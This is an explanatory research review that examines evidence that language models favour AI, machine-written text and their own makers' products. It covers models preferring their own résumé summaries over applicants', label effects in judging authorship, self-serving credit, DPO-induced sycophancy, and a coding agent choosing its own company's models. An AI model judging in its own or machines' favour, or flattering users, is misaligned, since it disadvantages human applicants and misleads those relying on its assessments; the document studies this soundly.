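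Every model had a positive gap in both experiments, but the 11 models aren't independent. If they were, and each was equally likely to err in either direction, all 11 would err towards AI only once in 2,048 times. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models make more similar errors. Two models with no publicly stated connection agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Trabelsi and colleagues therefore don't treat the agreement between models as a statistical test.

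The graduate counts are therefore the better evidence that models overrate AI as a field, but they support a modest effect more strongly than they support the headline figure of 28%. They also make it less likely that the prevailing wage explains the whole salary gap, since the two experiments have different weaknesses.

### Favouring a field or favouring machines

Overrating AI as a field is different from favouring machines over workers. People with AI job titles are workers, as are most people who will use an AI degree, so a model that overestimates their salaries is overvaluing one kind of human work relative to another. It might recommend the field because automated systems need skilled people to build and supervise them.

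An inflated salary estimate could still have serious consequences for users. It might lead a student to choose a particular course or an applicant to turn down a fair offer. We can't infer from either case whether the same model would blame an operator for a machine's mistake or trust software with less supervision.

Both kinds of preference could affect the same spending decision. If the manager of the pumping station asked for the five best uses of next year's budget, a model that habitually puts AI first might rank an AI monitoring system above a second supervisor or a simpler alarm. That would be a pro-automation tilt if the evidence favoured one of the alternatives. But none of the 100 prompts is about replacing or supervising workers, so the experiment doesn't show that this would happen. Guey and colleagues found a preference for AI-assisted hiring, which is closer to such a decision.

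A direct test would give the model several options for the station, with each option's cost and the number of faults it had caught. The researcher could then relabel the same system as "AI monitoring" or "automatic monitoring" and see whether its rank changed. Unlike the top-five lists, this test would have a correct answer. It would also separate a preference for AI from a preference for automation in general, since an ordinary pressure alarm is automated but few people would call it AI.

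### Asking models what they think of AI

Some researchers have instead given models attitude surveys like those people take. In *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis in Socially Important Issues*, Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa (2025) used 39 questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The questions covered topics such as excitement, trust, safety and the effect on jobs. Answers were scored from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more positive views.

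Seven models averaged 3.77, while three groups of people averaged 2.97, almost exactly the midpoint of the scale. GPT-4 scored highest, at 4.12. The least positive model, Google's Bard, scored 3.32, which was still above the 3.09 of the most positive human group.

This difference is consistent, but the human baseline is weak. Two of the three human groups, of 134 and 132 people, came from university networks in Serbia, and the third was 71 people from an international community of futurists. The two university groups differed by 0.32 points, two-fifths of the gap between people and models. The models answered in English, while the researchers translated the survey into Serbian for people. The tests took place around New Year 2024, so all seven models are now old.

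In *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values*, Bojić recalls a student's observation that commercial models seemed more favourable to AGI than open-source ones. Among the scores, only GPT-4's first place fits that observation. The open model Mistral-7B came within 0.01 points of GPT-4, and Bard came last. The three models from OpenAI and Google averaged 3.74, while the three open models from Mistral and Meta averaged 3.86. Bojić also notes that the study doesn't show that any company deliberately shaped its model's attitude.

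More recent surveys of people show how much the comparison depends on whom researchers ask. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 33% of AI practitioners and 10% of the public had favourable views of AI's long-term impact. The paper compares these figures with a 2025 survey by the American pollster Pew Research Center, in which 56% of experts and 17% of the public were favourable. A model that matched Pew's experts would look too optimistic beside the practitioners or either sample of the public.

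## How models judge machine-made and human-made work

When a manager asks a language model whether a colleague's or a chatbot's report on a seized pump is better, three separate effects could influence the answer. If the model wrote the chatbot's report itself, it might favour its own work, which is called self-preference bias. It might also favour the style of machine-written text, whichever model produced it. Finally, it might respond to a line naming the author, which is called a *label effect* and can occur even if the line is false.

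Models often choose machine-written text when nothing identifies the author, and less often when it is labelled as machine-written. The evidence that they prefer their own text to other models' text is much weaker.

### Products, papers and films

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had five models choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and the other by a model. The items were 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The human-written descriptions were real advertisements, abstracts and Wikipedia plot summaries. The prompts asked which product to recommend, which paper to use in a literature review, or which film to buy. Since the item was the same, it gave no reason to choose either description.

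Thirteen research assistants made the same kinds of choices without knowing who had written what. Six of them judged each kind of item. The machine-written versions they saw came only from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The table shows how often people and models chose the machine-written version.

| Item | Machine writer | People | Models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 points |
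| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 points |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 points |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 points |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 points |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 point |

Laurito and colleagues count only the difference in the last column as bias, reasoning that a real advantage of machine text, such as clearer wording, should appeal to people as well. Six people are too few to establish the 12-point gap for films, so that result is weak. The result for products is strong, because the small panel is unlikely to explain a gap of 53 points.

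Another problem with the film comparison is that the models' summaries could have differed from Wikipedia's in content as well as style. The models got only each film's title and year and had to write the plot from what they had learned in training. For products, they wrote from a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human advertisement, so both versions had roughly the same facts to draw on.

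Critics suggested that the machine text might simply communicate better. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) point out that shops often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that academics work hard on their abstracts. They accept that the models may be reacting to a familiar style rather than to the author's identity, and that this style may create a halo effect that improves the models' view of the product. That would still be a mistake, since an advertisement's prose is weak evidence of the product's quality.

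### Correcting for order

Some of the models strongly favoured whichever description came first. GPT-4 picked the first film 73% of the time, and Llama 3.1 70B picked the first product 73% of the time. Laurito and colleagues therefore showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

Averaging can still hide a real preference, because a model that always picks the first option will choose the machine's text exactly half the time. If position decides a share *f* of the choices, and the model picks the machine's text in a share *c* of the rest, the average is

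0.5*f* + (1 − *f*)*c*.

In an example from the paper, a model picks the first item 80% of the time and chooses machine text in 90% of the remaining cases. On average, it chooses machine text 58% of the time (half of the 80%, plus 90% of the other 20%), which looks like a mild preference.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 27 runs for which researchers had recorded the position of each text. In the median run, position decided the model's choice on 40% of the items. Removing those items changed the rate at which a model chose machine text by 14.5 points on average and 42 points at most. The published rates may therefore understate how strongly some models prefer machine prose.

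### Own text or any machine text

The same five models wrote the descriptions and chose between them, so the data can also show whether each model favoured its own text. Żatuchin calculated how often models chose their own text and subtracted how often they chose text by the other four. Every model appears equally often as writer and as judge, so a model whose text all the judges tend to choose, or one that tends to choose any machine text, doesn't distort the result.

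For products, models chose their own text over the human version 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5% of the time, a premium of 1.3 points for their own text. The premium was −1.0 points for papers and 5.4 for films. Across all three it was 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. As a check, Żatuchin recalculated the premium for all 120 ways of pairing the five judges with the five writers, counting the paired writer's text as the judge's own. In 17 of these pairings, the premium was at least as large as the real one.

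The data would almost certainly have revealed a premium of five points, but could easily have missed one of two or three. Meanwhile, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. What these models have in common is a liking for machine text, and any extra liking for their own is small by comparison. (Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business. The analysis uses Laurito and colleagues' public data.)

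Other studies in Żatuchin's review give mixed results. One tested 20 models on pairs of texts of equal quality. Eight favoured their own text and nine favoured the alternative.

Self-preference is clearer when the text contains an answer to a question. In a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues, four models answered questions using two passages, one found by a search and one written by a model. Żatuchin's reanalysis found that they leaned towards the model-written passage more when they had written it themselves (an average score of 0.595, compared with 0.447 for passages by other models). Models from the same family favoured each other's passages almost as much as their own. But a passage that a model writes in answer to a question states the answer it would have given anyway, so the model may be agreeing with the content rather than favouring its own writing.

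### Résumés and simulated hiring

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied hiring, where the stakes for people are higher. They removed the summary at the top of 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before AI writing tools became common. Nine models each wrote a new summary from the rest of each résumé. Each model then saw the human summary and its own, in random order, and chose the stronger one.

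The paper reports a self-preference of 67% to 82% in the larger models, after adjusting for quality. This is not how often they chose their own summary. It is the chance that a model chose its own summary minus the chance that it chose the human one. If *p* is the first chance, the gap is

*g* = *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

GPT-4o's gap of 82% means that it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time, and a gap of 67% means about 84%. Two smaller models had gaps of only 28% and 11.6%, and the smallest model, with a billion parameters, showed no significant preference for its own summaries.

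The researchers adjusted for quality using measurable features of the text, including length, vocabulary, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé. These features are only loosely related to how good a summary is, so the researchers also recruited 18 people to compare summaries without knowing their source. For every combination of writers, three people judged 30 pairs each. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summary even when the human judges thought the human-written one was better. This evidence is more persuasive than the statistical adjustment, although it depends on the taste of a few people.

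The comparison may still have been uneven. The human summaries ranged from three to 1,216 words, while the researchers told the models to write between 32 and 84 words, the middle half of the human lengths. A model could also mention achievements that the applicant had listed further down but left out of the summary. The judge saw only the summaries, so the model's version could have contained more relevant information about the same person.

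Xu and colleagues ran a second version that largely deals with this problem. They told the models to improve the wording of the existing summary without changing the applicant's experience or qualifications. The preference was weaker but did not disappear, and for some models the gap still exceeded 90%.

These comparisons with human summaries can't show whether a model prefers its own text or machine text in general. Self-preference was much weaker when the researchers compared models with each other. After the adjustment for quality, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries by 12% over GPT-4o's and 15.5% over Llama's. A gap of 12% means choosing its own 56 times in 100. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and Llama showed little preference. When human judgements were the standard, none of the three significantly favoured itself. Much of what the paper calls self-preference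 could therefore be the shared taste that Żatuchin found.

The researchers also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In each run, they entered five candidates twice each, once with a human-written summary and once with a summary by the model doing the screening. The model then picked four of the ten résumés for interview. Without a preference, it would pick two of each kind on average. Over 30 runs per occupation, the résumés with model-written summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture. Elsewhere, Xu and colleagues use "more likely" for a difference between two probabilities instead of a ratio. If they do so here, the relative advantage is larger than 23% to 60%.

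The simulation included no résumés written by a different model from the employer's, so it shows what happens to applicants who write without AI but not to those who use another model. It also used only two versions of résumés for the same five people, while real employers see a wider range of applicants.

### Reducing the preference without improving the judgement

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. They told the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé and to consider only its content. Separately, they took a majority vote among the original model and two small Llama models with little self-preference. The last column below, added for this report, shows what would happen if the two extra voters voted at random.

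| Model | Original gap | After the instruction | After the vote | With two coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% | 39.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% | 36% |

In a majority vote, two coin tosses overrule the original model only when both go against it, which happens a quarter of the time. This turns a chance of *p* into 0.75*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*), which halves the gap. Most of the improvement from voting could therefore come from added noise, and an employer who used it might get shortlists that were fairer but also more random. The instruction doesn't add this randomness, but it worked well for only one of the three models.

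### Telling bias from better writing

Laurito and colleagues used people's choices to allow for differences in quality, and Xu and colleagues added measurements of the text. Both methods can fail if a model responds to a real merit that the people overlook and the measurements don't capture.

Tasks with a correct answer avoid this difficulty. Żatuchin's review describes a study of such tasks in which most of strong models' preference for their own answers was justified, because those answers were right. In another study, a program checked the answers and four mid-tier models showed no self-preference, although the study could have missed an effect of less than 13 points. Résumés and incident reports have no single correct answer, so they can't be checked this way.

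In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, chose ingredients for a story instead of writing prose. Each model picked 20 sentences from a fixed list of 200, and did so 30 times. The models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without knowing who had made them. Every model chose from the same sentences, so no selection could have a distinctive writing style. The choices still differed enough for a simple program to identify the model behind a selection about half the time, against 10% by chance.

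Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average ratings. The gap was largest for Kimi K2.6, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other model also rated Kimi's selections among the best, so the gap alone does not show strong self-preference. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when the researchers excluded two models that gave almost everything similar ratings. The researchers also found no significant self-preference in a separate analysis of all ten models.

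With this control, the task contains no prose, so the experiment can't detect whether models like machine prose for how it sounds. Together with Żatuchin's analysis, though, the result makes it doubtful that recent models have much preference for their own work when they don't know whose it is.

### When a label names the author

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues labelled each selection with its source, sometimes falsely. The models gave selections labelled "your own selection" about 4.9 on average, and those labelled "another language model" about 4.5. The true source made almost no difference to the scores. All ten models rated selections higher under the first label than under the second, even though they hadn't favoured their own work when the source was hidden.

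Both of those labels describe a machine. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, tested human and machine labels using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of these versions from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. Then 556 people and 13 models chose which of the two passages better matched the style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels, so that GPT-4's passage appeared as Queneau's.

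In a second study, 14 models judged passages written by 14 models, again comparing them with Queneau's. The table shows how often each group chose the machine's passage.

| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Shift between the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 models, second study | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

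People and models both favoured work labelled as human, but the labels shifted the 13 models' judgements 2.5 times as much as people's. All 13 models were more affected than people were on average. The shift is the difference between judgements under two opposite labels, so it is larger than the effect of adding a correct label. When correctly labelled, GPT-4's passages lost 19.6 points with models and 7.5 with people.

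The original labels were unequal, since one named a celebrated author and the other a chatbot. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test on models, first with the labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", then with "written by a human" and "written by an award-winning AI". Both times the shift was about as large as with the original labels, so Queneau's fame can't be the main cause. The comparison with people is less certain, because a participant may skim past a label that a model processes along with the rest of the prompt.

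One of the styles forbids the letter "e", a rule that anyone can check. Wright's translation follows the rule, but GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. Models chose GPT-4's version in 28.9% of runs when it was labelled correctly and in 63.9% when it was labelled as human-written. People chose it less often when it was labelled as human-written (18.2%, down from 38.7%), though only about 30 people saw each version. One model, GPT-4o mini, praised GPT-4's version for leaving out the letter.

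The models' reasons changed with the labels too. With correct labels, they praised the phonetic spelling in Wright's Cockney version as a commitment to the accent. When the labels were swapped, Claude Sonnet 4 called the same spelling "nearly incomprehensible". In the second study, swapping the labels reversed the choice in 32.5% of 5,846 comparisons. A manager who asks a model why one incident report is better could get a convincing explanation, even if the model would have argued for the other report had the labels been swapped.

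### How both preferences can exist in one model

A model can prefer machine-written prose when it sees only the text and still favour human authorship when the text is labelled, because the label adds information about who wrote it. The label may or may not outweigh the model's preference for the text, depending on how strong that preference is.

The second Queneau study gives a rough idea of the label's strength. Without labels, the odds of choosing the machine's passage were 54.5 to 45.5, or 1.20. With correct labels they were 39.9 to 60.1, or 0.66. The label therefore multiplied the odds by about 0.55. Suppose it would do the same to the choices in Laurito and colleagues' study:

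| Machine text | Chosen without a label | Odds | Odds × 0.55 | Chosen with a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's product descriptions | 89% | 8.1 | 4.5 | 82% |
| GPT-3.5's abstracts | 60% | 1.5 | 0.83 | 45% |

On this assumption, accurately labelling who or what wrote each text would reverse the mild preference for GPT-3.5's abstracts but barely weaken the strong one for GPT-4's product descriptions. Nobody has tested this, and a label may matter less for an advertisement than for literature, where people expect a human author to mean something.

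The material also differs between the studies. The 13 models had no preference between unlabelled texts by GPT-4 and Queneau, and the 14 models in the second study only slightly preferred the machine's text. Laurito and colleagues compared machine text with shop descriptions, and Xu and colleagues compared it with job seekers' summaries. Models may prefer machine text most when the human text is ordinary and the task calls for smooth, complete, conventional prose. An incident report is closer to a résumé than to Queneau's writing in this respect, so models might rate a chatbot's unlabelled report well.

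### Whether models give themselves credit

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* examined how players judged their own part in an outcome, rather than a finished text. It tested for the self-serving habit of claiming more credit for successes than blame for failures. Pairs of players decided how far to go towards a reward, and the risk of attack by a predator rose the further they went. They shared the result, and each player then rated their own responsibility for it from 0 to 1.

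The 764 people claimed 0.081 more credit for successes than blame for failures. The 800 model agents showed the same pattern, but with a smaller difference of 0.031. People who had taken a bigger risk than their partner also accepted extra blame after an attack. Each additional step towards the predator raised their share of the blame by 0.066, compared with 0.036 for the agents.

All 800 agents were copies of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, with instructions to be cautious, neutral or bold. Their partners were models too, so the experiment can't show whether a model would shift blame onto a human partner. The result is evidence against an exaggerated self-serving bias in this model, but only weak evidence about other models.

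In other settings, models can rate an action more favourably when it is presented as their own, as Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias*.

A model can also condemn someone for reasoning as it does. In Vitali and Banaji's *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the numbers of men and women in a profession to estimate who was more likely to be a doctor. They then harshly judged a hypothetical person who reasoned the same way, and were harsher than human participants. The models judged only humans, so it isn't clear whether they would have judged a machine less harshly.

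Developers have begun to test their own models for self-preference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test of whether Claude models rate a transcript more highly when told that Claude wrote it. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of that part of the card, the bias was below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. The older Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, and Sonnet 4.6 fell in between. An independent test in *The Quiet Bundling* found that coding agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 did not rate code from their own company more favourably.

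Anthropic's test measures the effect of a label. A model could pass it and still choose unlabelled machine text nine times out of ten, as models did with GPT-4's product descriptions. To rule out both the label effect and a preference for unlabelled machine text, a developer would also have to compare unlabelled human and machine texts of similar quality.

### From liking machine prose to excusing machines

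A model that prefers machine-written text will not necessarily defend automation when it fails, because who wrote a text is separate from what the text is about. The product descriptions in Laurito and colleagues' study were about goods for sale, and the résumé summaries were about people. A chatbot's report on the seized pump could blame the software entirely, and a model that chose that report for its style would be choosing the account more critical of the software.

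A model can prefer machine-written text without being lenient toward machines. GPT-4 was one of the five models that chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, yet in Chu and colleagues' experiments it blamed machine drivers more than human ones for the same harm. The two studies may have used different versions of GPT-4.

One way the preference could still affect how a model describes a failure is through agreement. If the model that wrote the chatbot's report also judges it, the model may favour the report because it agrees with the conclusion, as may have happened in Tan and colleagues' experiment. This would reinforce any tendency the model already had to blame supervisors or software, but it wouldn't create one.

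The other way is through selection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of chatbots' incident reports lead with the supervisor's failure and 50% of colleagues' reports do. Someone who picked between a chatbot's report and a colleague's at random would end up with a supervisor-first report 60% of the time. A model that picked the chatbot's report 89% of the time would do so in

0.89 × 0.70 + 0.11 × 0.50 = 0.678,

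or about 68% of cases. The taste for machine prose would add eight points. If chatbots' reports led with the software more often than colleagues' did, the same taste would shift the balance towards blaming the machine.

A researcher could separate the effects of style and framing by having a colleague and a chatbot each write two reports on the same facts, one leading with the supervisor's failure and one with the software's. Comparing the colleague's report with the chatbot's when both lead with the same failure would measure a model's preference for machine-written prose. Comparing the two reports by the same author would measure its preference between the two framings. A model that chose the chatbot's prose 85% of the time but split evenly between the framings would be biased in judging machine-made work but not in describing machine failure.

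## Where these leanings could come from

The leanings described in earlier sections could come from the text that models learn from, from post-training, from what a prompt tells a model about its own identity, or from the wording of the question. Experiments show that each of the last three can change what a model recommends. Most of those experiments compare one brand or AI company with another, so they show only how a lean towards machines could arise.

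### How a crash statistic changed as people repeated it

A familiar claim in writing about automated vehicles is that human error causes over 90% of crashes. A model that absorbed this claim might start by assuming that the person was at fault.

The usual source is *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a two-page fact sheet from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Between 2005 and 2007, investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes and normally assigned each one a single "critical reason". They assigned it to the driver in 94% of crashes, the vehicle in 2% and the environment in 2%. In the rest, the reason was unknown.

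A critical reason is the immediate reason for the event that led to the crash, and often the last failure in a chain. According to the fact sheet, it is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" or as assigning fault. At the pumping station, the supervisor's failure came last, so a survey using this rule would count the seized pump as human error, however bad the software was.

The method also made vehicle faults hard to find, because investigators did not inspect the vehicles in detail and mostly relied on what they could see from outside, such as worn tyres. People were driving these cars, so the last failure was usually theirs. If software had been driving, investigators using the same method would probably have assigned most of the critical reasons to the software. The 94% figure therefore can't show that machines would drive better.

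Other studies have produced similar numbers. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, cites a 1979 study in which driver error contributed to 92.6% of accidents. Stanford CIS (2013), a page from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, lists a British study that put the figure at 95% and an American one that put it at 99%. These figures support the claim that human error plays a part in most crashes, but an error can contribute to a crash that a better road or car would have prevented.

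NHTSA's caution soon disappeared. According to FleetOwner's *The 94% number* (2016), the agency's head, Mark Rosekind, said in January 2016 that a human mistake was the "critical factor" in 94% of *fatal* crashes, and presented autonomous vehicles as a possible remedy. The survey's figure was for crashes in general. An official document on automated driving, quoted by Popular Science, then had Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao calling human error "the major factor" in 94% of fatal crashes. In 2022, the HRI Podcast attributed 94% of car crashes to human error and immediately added that autonomous vehicles don't get drunk, high or distracted.

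A Maine resident sent the fact sheet to the state legislature with a note opposing vehicle safety inspections, on the grounds that drivers cause 94% of accidents and mechanical failure only 2%. But according to the fact sheet, nobody had inspected the vehicles properly.

Research papers repeat the claim too. El-Yabroudi, Pothuguntla and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Generative AI for Text Analysis of California Autonomous Vehicle Crashes OL316*, write that over 90% of accidents "are linked to human error", without mentioning critical reasons. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity who was at fault in the more serious of 728 crashes involving autonomous vehicles. The chatbots often named the human driver of the other car. That may well be right, since the autonomous vehicle was stationary in 43% of all the crashes. But the chatbots based their answers on reports filed by the companies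 testing the vehicles.

None of this shows that the statistic has changed how any model assigns blame. To find out, a developer could train two copies of a model, one on text that includes the claim and one on text without it, and give both the same crash stories. If both blamed the human driver equally, this explanation would be wrong for that claim. A weaker but much easier check is to put the statistic in the prompt and see whether blame shifts.

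### Why training text predicts no single direction

The same training text also contains plenty of criticism of the statistic and distrust of machines. Streetsblog USA's *The 94 solution we need to understand the causes of crashes* (2020) quotes NHTSA's caution in full and criticises the organisations that ignore it. Vice published an article titled *Famous statistic blaming car crashes on human error is wrong*. There are also headlines like "Computer Mistake" and studies in which people blame a lone machine more than a lone human. GPT-4 blamed machine drivers more harshly than human drivers, so if the human-error claim influenced those ratings, something else outweighed it.

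Attributing these leanings to training data is a poor explanation unless it specifies which text affects which answers. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that public discussion associates AI with growth, innovation and future value, which could explain why models recommend AI as a field of study. Writing about accidents could teach models quite different associations, so the same model might praise AI in career advice and blame it for a crash.

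This account fits the mixed results, but it is easy to devise after seeing them. Researchers can test it on a *base model*, which has learned from raw text but has had no post-training. If the account is right, the base model should continue the opening of a careers article with praise for AI more often than for other fields, but it should not describe the machine unusually favourably when continuing the opening of an accident report. If it favoured AI equally in both, separate associations could not explain the difference.

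### What a probe of internal representations can prove

The first version of Trabelsi and colleagues' paper looked for such an association inside the models. A language model represents each piece of text as a vector, a long list of numbers, and texts that it processes in similar ways tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. A standard measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*,

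cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The researchers measured how similar 12 open-weight models' representations of academic fields were to their representations of generic prompts about academic fields. "Artificial Intelligence" had the highest similarity, whether the prompt was positive, negative or neutral.

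The most informative result is that AI was close to the negative prompts as well as the positive ones. If the measure captured approval, AI should have been further from the negative prompts. Its closeness to both suggests that AI is central to how the models represent academic fields, much as a famous politician might come to mind for both "best leader" and "worst leader". That could help explain why AI appears in so many top-five lists. It explains the inflated salary estimates less naturally, because for those AI would have to seem more valuable, not just more prominent.

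A probe like this also can't establish a cause. The similarity might have no effect on the model's answers, and it might partly reflect how often a phrase appears in the training text. To test for a cause, researchers would have to alter the representation while the model runs and see whether the model recommends AI less often. A simpler experiment would ask for the five *worst* fields to study. If AI often appeared there too, its prominence would explain much of its place in the "best" lists. The October 2026 version of the paper leaves out the probe.

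### How post-training could turn a mild preference into a habit

Post-training could create a lean even if raters had only a slight taste for upbeat answers. Suppose two answers to a question about careers are equally likely at first, one enthusiastic about AI and one cautious, and raters prefer the enthusiastic one 60% of the time. Their odds of preferring it are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. In the standard theory, training raises the preferred answer's probability but applies a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model. At the theoretical optimum, the model's odds of giving the enthusiastic answer are

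1.5^(1/β).

With β = 1, the model would give that answer 60% of the time, matching the raters. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model would give it 98% of the time. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, but the calculation shows how a model could come to give an answer almost every time when only a small majority of raters prefer it.

*How Language Models Learn Taste* provides the best evidence that this stage changes recommendations. It followed three open models through training, and their developers released a copy after each stage. The first stage of post-training, supervised fine-tuning, teaches a model to imitate example answers. The next, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers to train the model towards the one marked as better.

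The test used 26 product categories in which models tend to name one brand as the market leader but recommend another. For running shoes, for example, they name Nike but recommend Brooks. Fine-tuning barely changed the base model's choice between the two brands. DPO then raised the recommended brand's share by 11, 16 and 24 percentage points in the three models. The preference data contained almost no examples of such recommendations. In 260,000 pairs used for one of the models, the better answer named the recommended brand three times and the worse answer named it once.

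The same thing happened with subjects other than brands. When one model was asked to choose a sauce, its probability of choosing pesto rose from 5% before post-training to 27% after fine-tuning and 67% after DPO. A lean towards AI could presumably arise in the same way, even if none of the training pairs were about AI.

It is also unclear whose preferences the models acquire, since other models often replace human raters. GPT-4o rated the answers in the training data for Tulu 3, one of the three models. Where GPT-4o and Tulu's base model favoured different brands, DPO moved Tulu's choice towards GPT-4o's by 8 points (90% interval 2 to 14). If a judge model favours AI, the models it helps to train could acquire that preference too.

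The brand results could just as easily predict the opposite for AI, though. DPO tended to raise brands that the base model found *less* obvious. AI is arguably the most obvious answer to a question about what to study, so the same tendency might push a model towards something more unusual. (The tendency is weak, with correlations of −0.14 to −0.23, and DPO did not lower the obvious brand in categories where models recommend the market leader anyway.)

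Post-training doesn't always make advice more pleasing, either. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) measured how often OLMo-2, another open model, put comforting the user ahead of the user's actual goal. The rate was 35.2% in the base model, 24.8% after fine-tuning and 9.6% after DPO. When users were upset and also had a practical constraint to work around, fine-tuning made no difference (52.3% before and after), but DPO cut the rate to 13.8%.

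*How Language Models Learn Taste* also cites Blank and colleagues (2026), however, who found that sycophantic agreement appeared in OLMo 3 7B at the DPO stage. The two results are compatible because comforting someone and agreeing with them are different behaviours. But together they rule out a general claim that preference training makes models tell users what they want to hear. The effect depends on what the judges reward, and none of these studies measured that for questions about AI.

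Trabelsi and colleagues' experiments can't show whether AI's prominence in the answers comes from post-training, because all 11 of their models had already been through it. Someone could run the same top-five questions on released versions of the models from before and after post-training, rewording the questions as sentences for the base models to complete. If the base models put AI first as often as the post-trained ones do, post-training is not the source of its prominence.

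### Telling a model who it is

Most chatbots start every conversation with hidden instructions, called a system prompt, that tell the model its name and who made it. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) found out how much this can matter when one of their experiments failed to replicate.

Researchers gave models a list of good and bad words and two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and asked them to write one of the names after each word. On ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o gave its own name to the good words and the rival's to the bad ones about 90% of the time against Claude and 98% against Gemini. Through OpenAI's programming interface, which doesn't add the usual system prompt, the figures fell to 51% and 53%, no different from chance. Without the prompt, GPT-4o didn't reliably identify itself, and when asked which version of Claude it was, it answered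 Claude 2.0.

Adding one line that told the model it was ChatGPT restored the preference (91% and 94%). Telling the model it was the rival reversed the preference, and it favoured GPT in under 1% of cases. The line "You are not ChatGPT" did not have the same effect as "You are ChatGPT", so mentioning the name can't by itself explain the result.

The researchers then posed as executives and asked for ratings of security software and a hospital chatbot, each running on one of the two models. These are GPT-4o's average ratings on a seven-point scale, for quality in the first case and safety in the second:

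| Product | Identity in the prompt | GPT-powered | Gemini-powered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security software | ChatGPT | 5.74 | 5.62 |
| Security software | Gemini | 5.60 | 5.88 |
| Hospital chatbot | ChatGPT | 4.77 | 4.61 |
| Hospital chatbot | Gemini | 4.57 | 5.12 |

Changing the identity that the prompt gave the model shifted the gap between the two hospital chatbots' ratings by 0.70 points, from 0.15 in favour of the GPT version to 0.55 in favour of the Gemini one. The shift for the security software was 0.40 points. Instructing the models to be neutral and unbiased barely helped. The effect was less consistent in Gemini 2.0 Flash, which sometimes rated the rival's product higher even when the prompt correctly told the model it was Gemini.

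Lehr and colleagues ask whether models might also be biased towards their own operation. Their experiments can't answer that, because both options in every product comparison were AI systems. A model could prefer a hospital chatbot built on itself to one built on a rival and still prefer a nurse to either. An experiment testing whether identity is linked to a pro-automation bias would need to include the nurse as an option and vary whether the model is told that it is an AI assistant, told that it is a human consultant, or given no identity.

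Some evidence suggests that AI's prominence in models' advice doesn't depend on their identity as AIs. In Trabelsi and colleagues' top-five experiment, the system prompt included formatting instructions but didn't identify the models as AIs, and AI still appeared in three-quarters of the lists. An explicit reminder, which Trabelsi and colleagues suggest as one possible origin, therefore isn't necessary. Identity could still play a part, because a model may have learned in training that it is an AI.

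Instructions can strongly affect which company's products a model chooses. *The Quiet Bundling* tested Claude Opus 4.6 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. When a program needed to call an AI model and the choice was open, Claude Code picked an Anthropic model more than 80% of the time, and 88% of the time even when the prompt described OpenAI's as faster and better documented. Without Claude Code's built-in instructions, the same model picked Anthropic's only 22% of the time, and 16% when the prompt praised OpenAI's.

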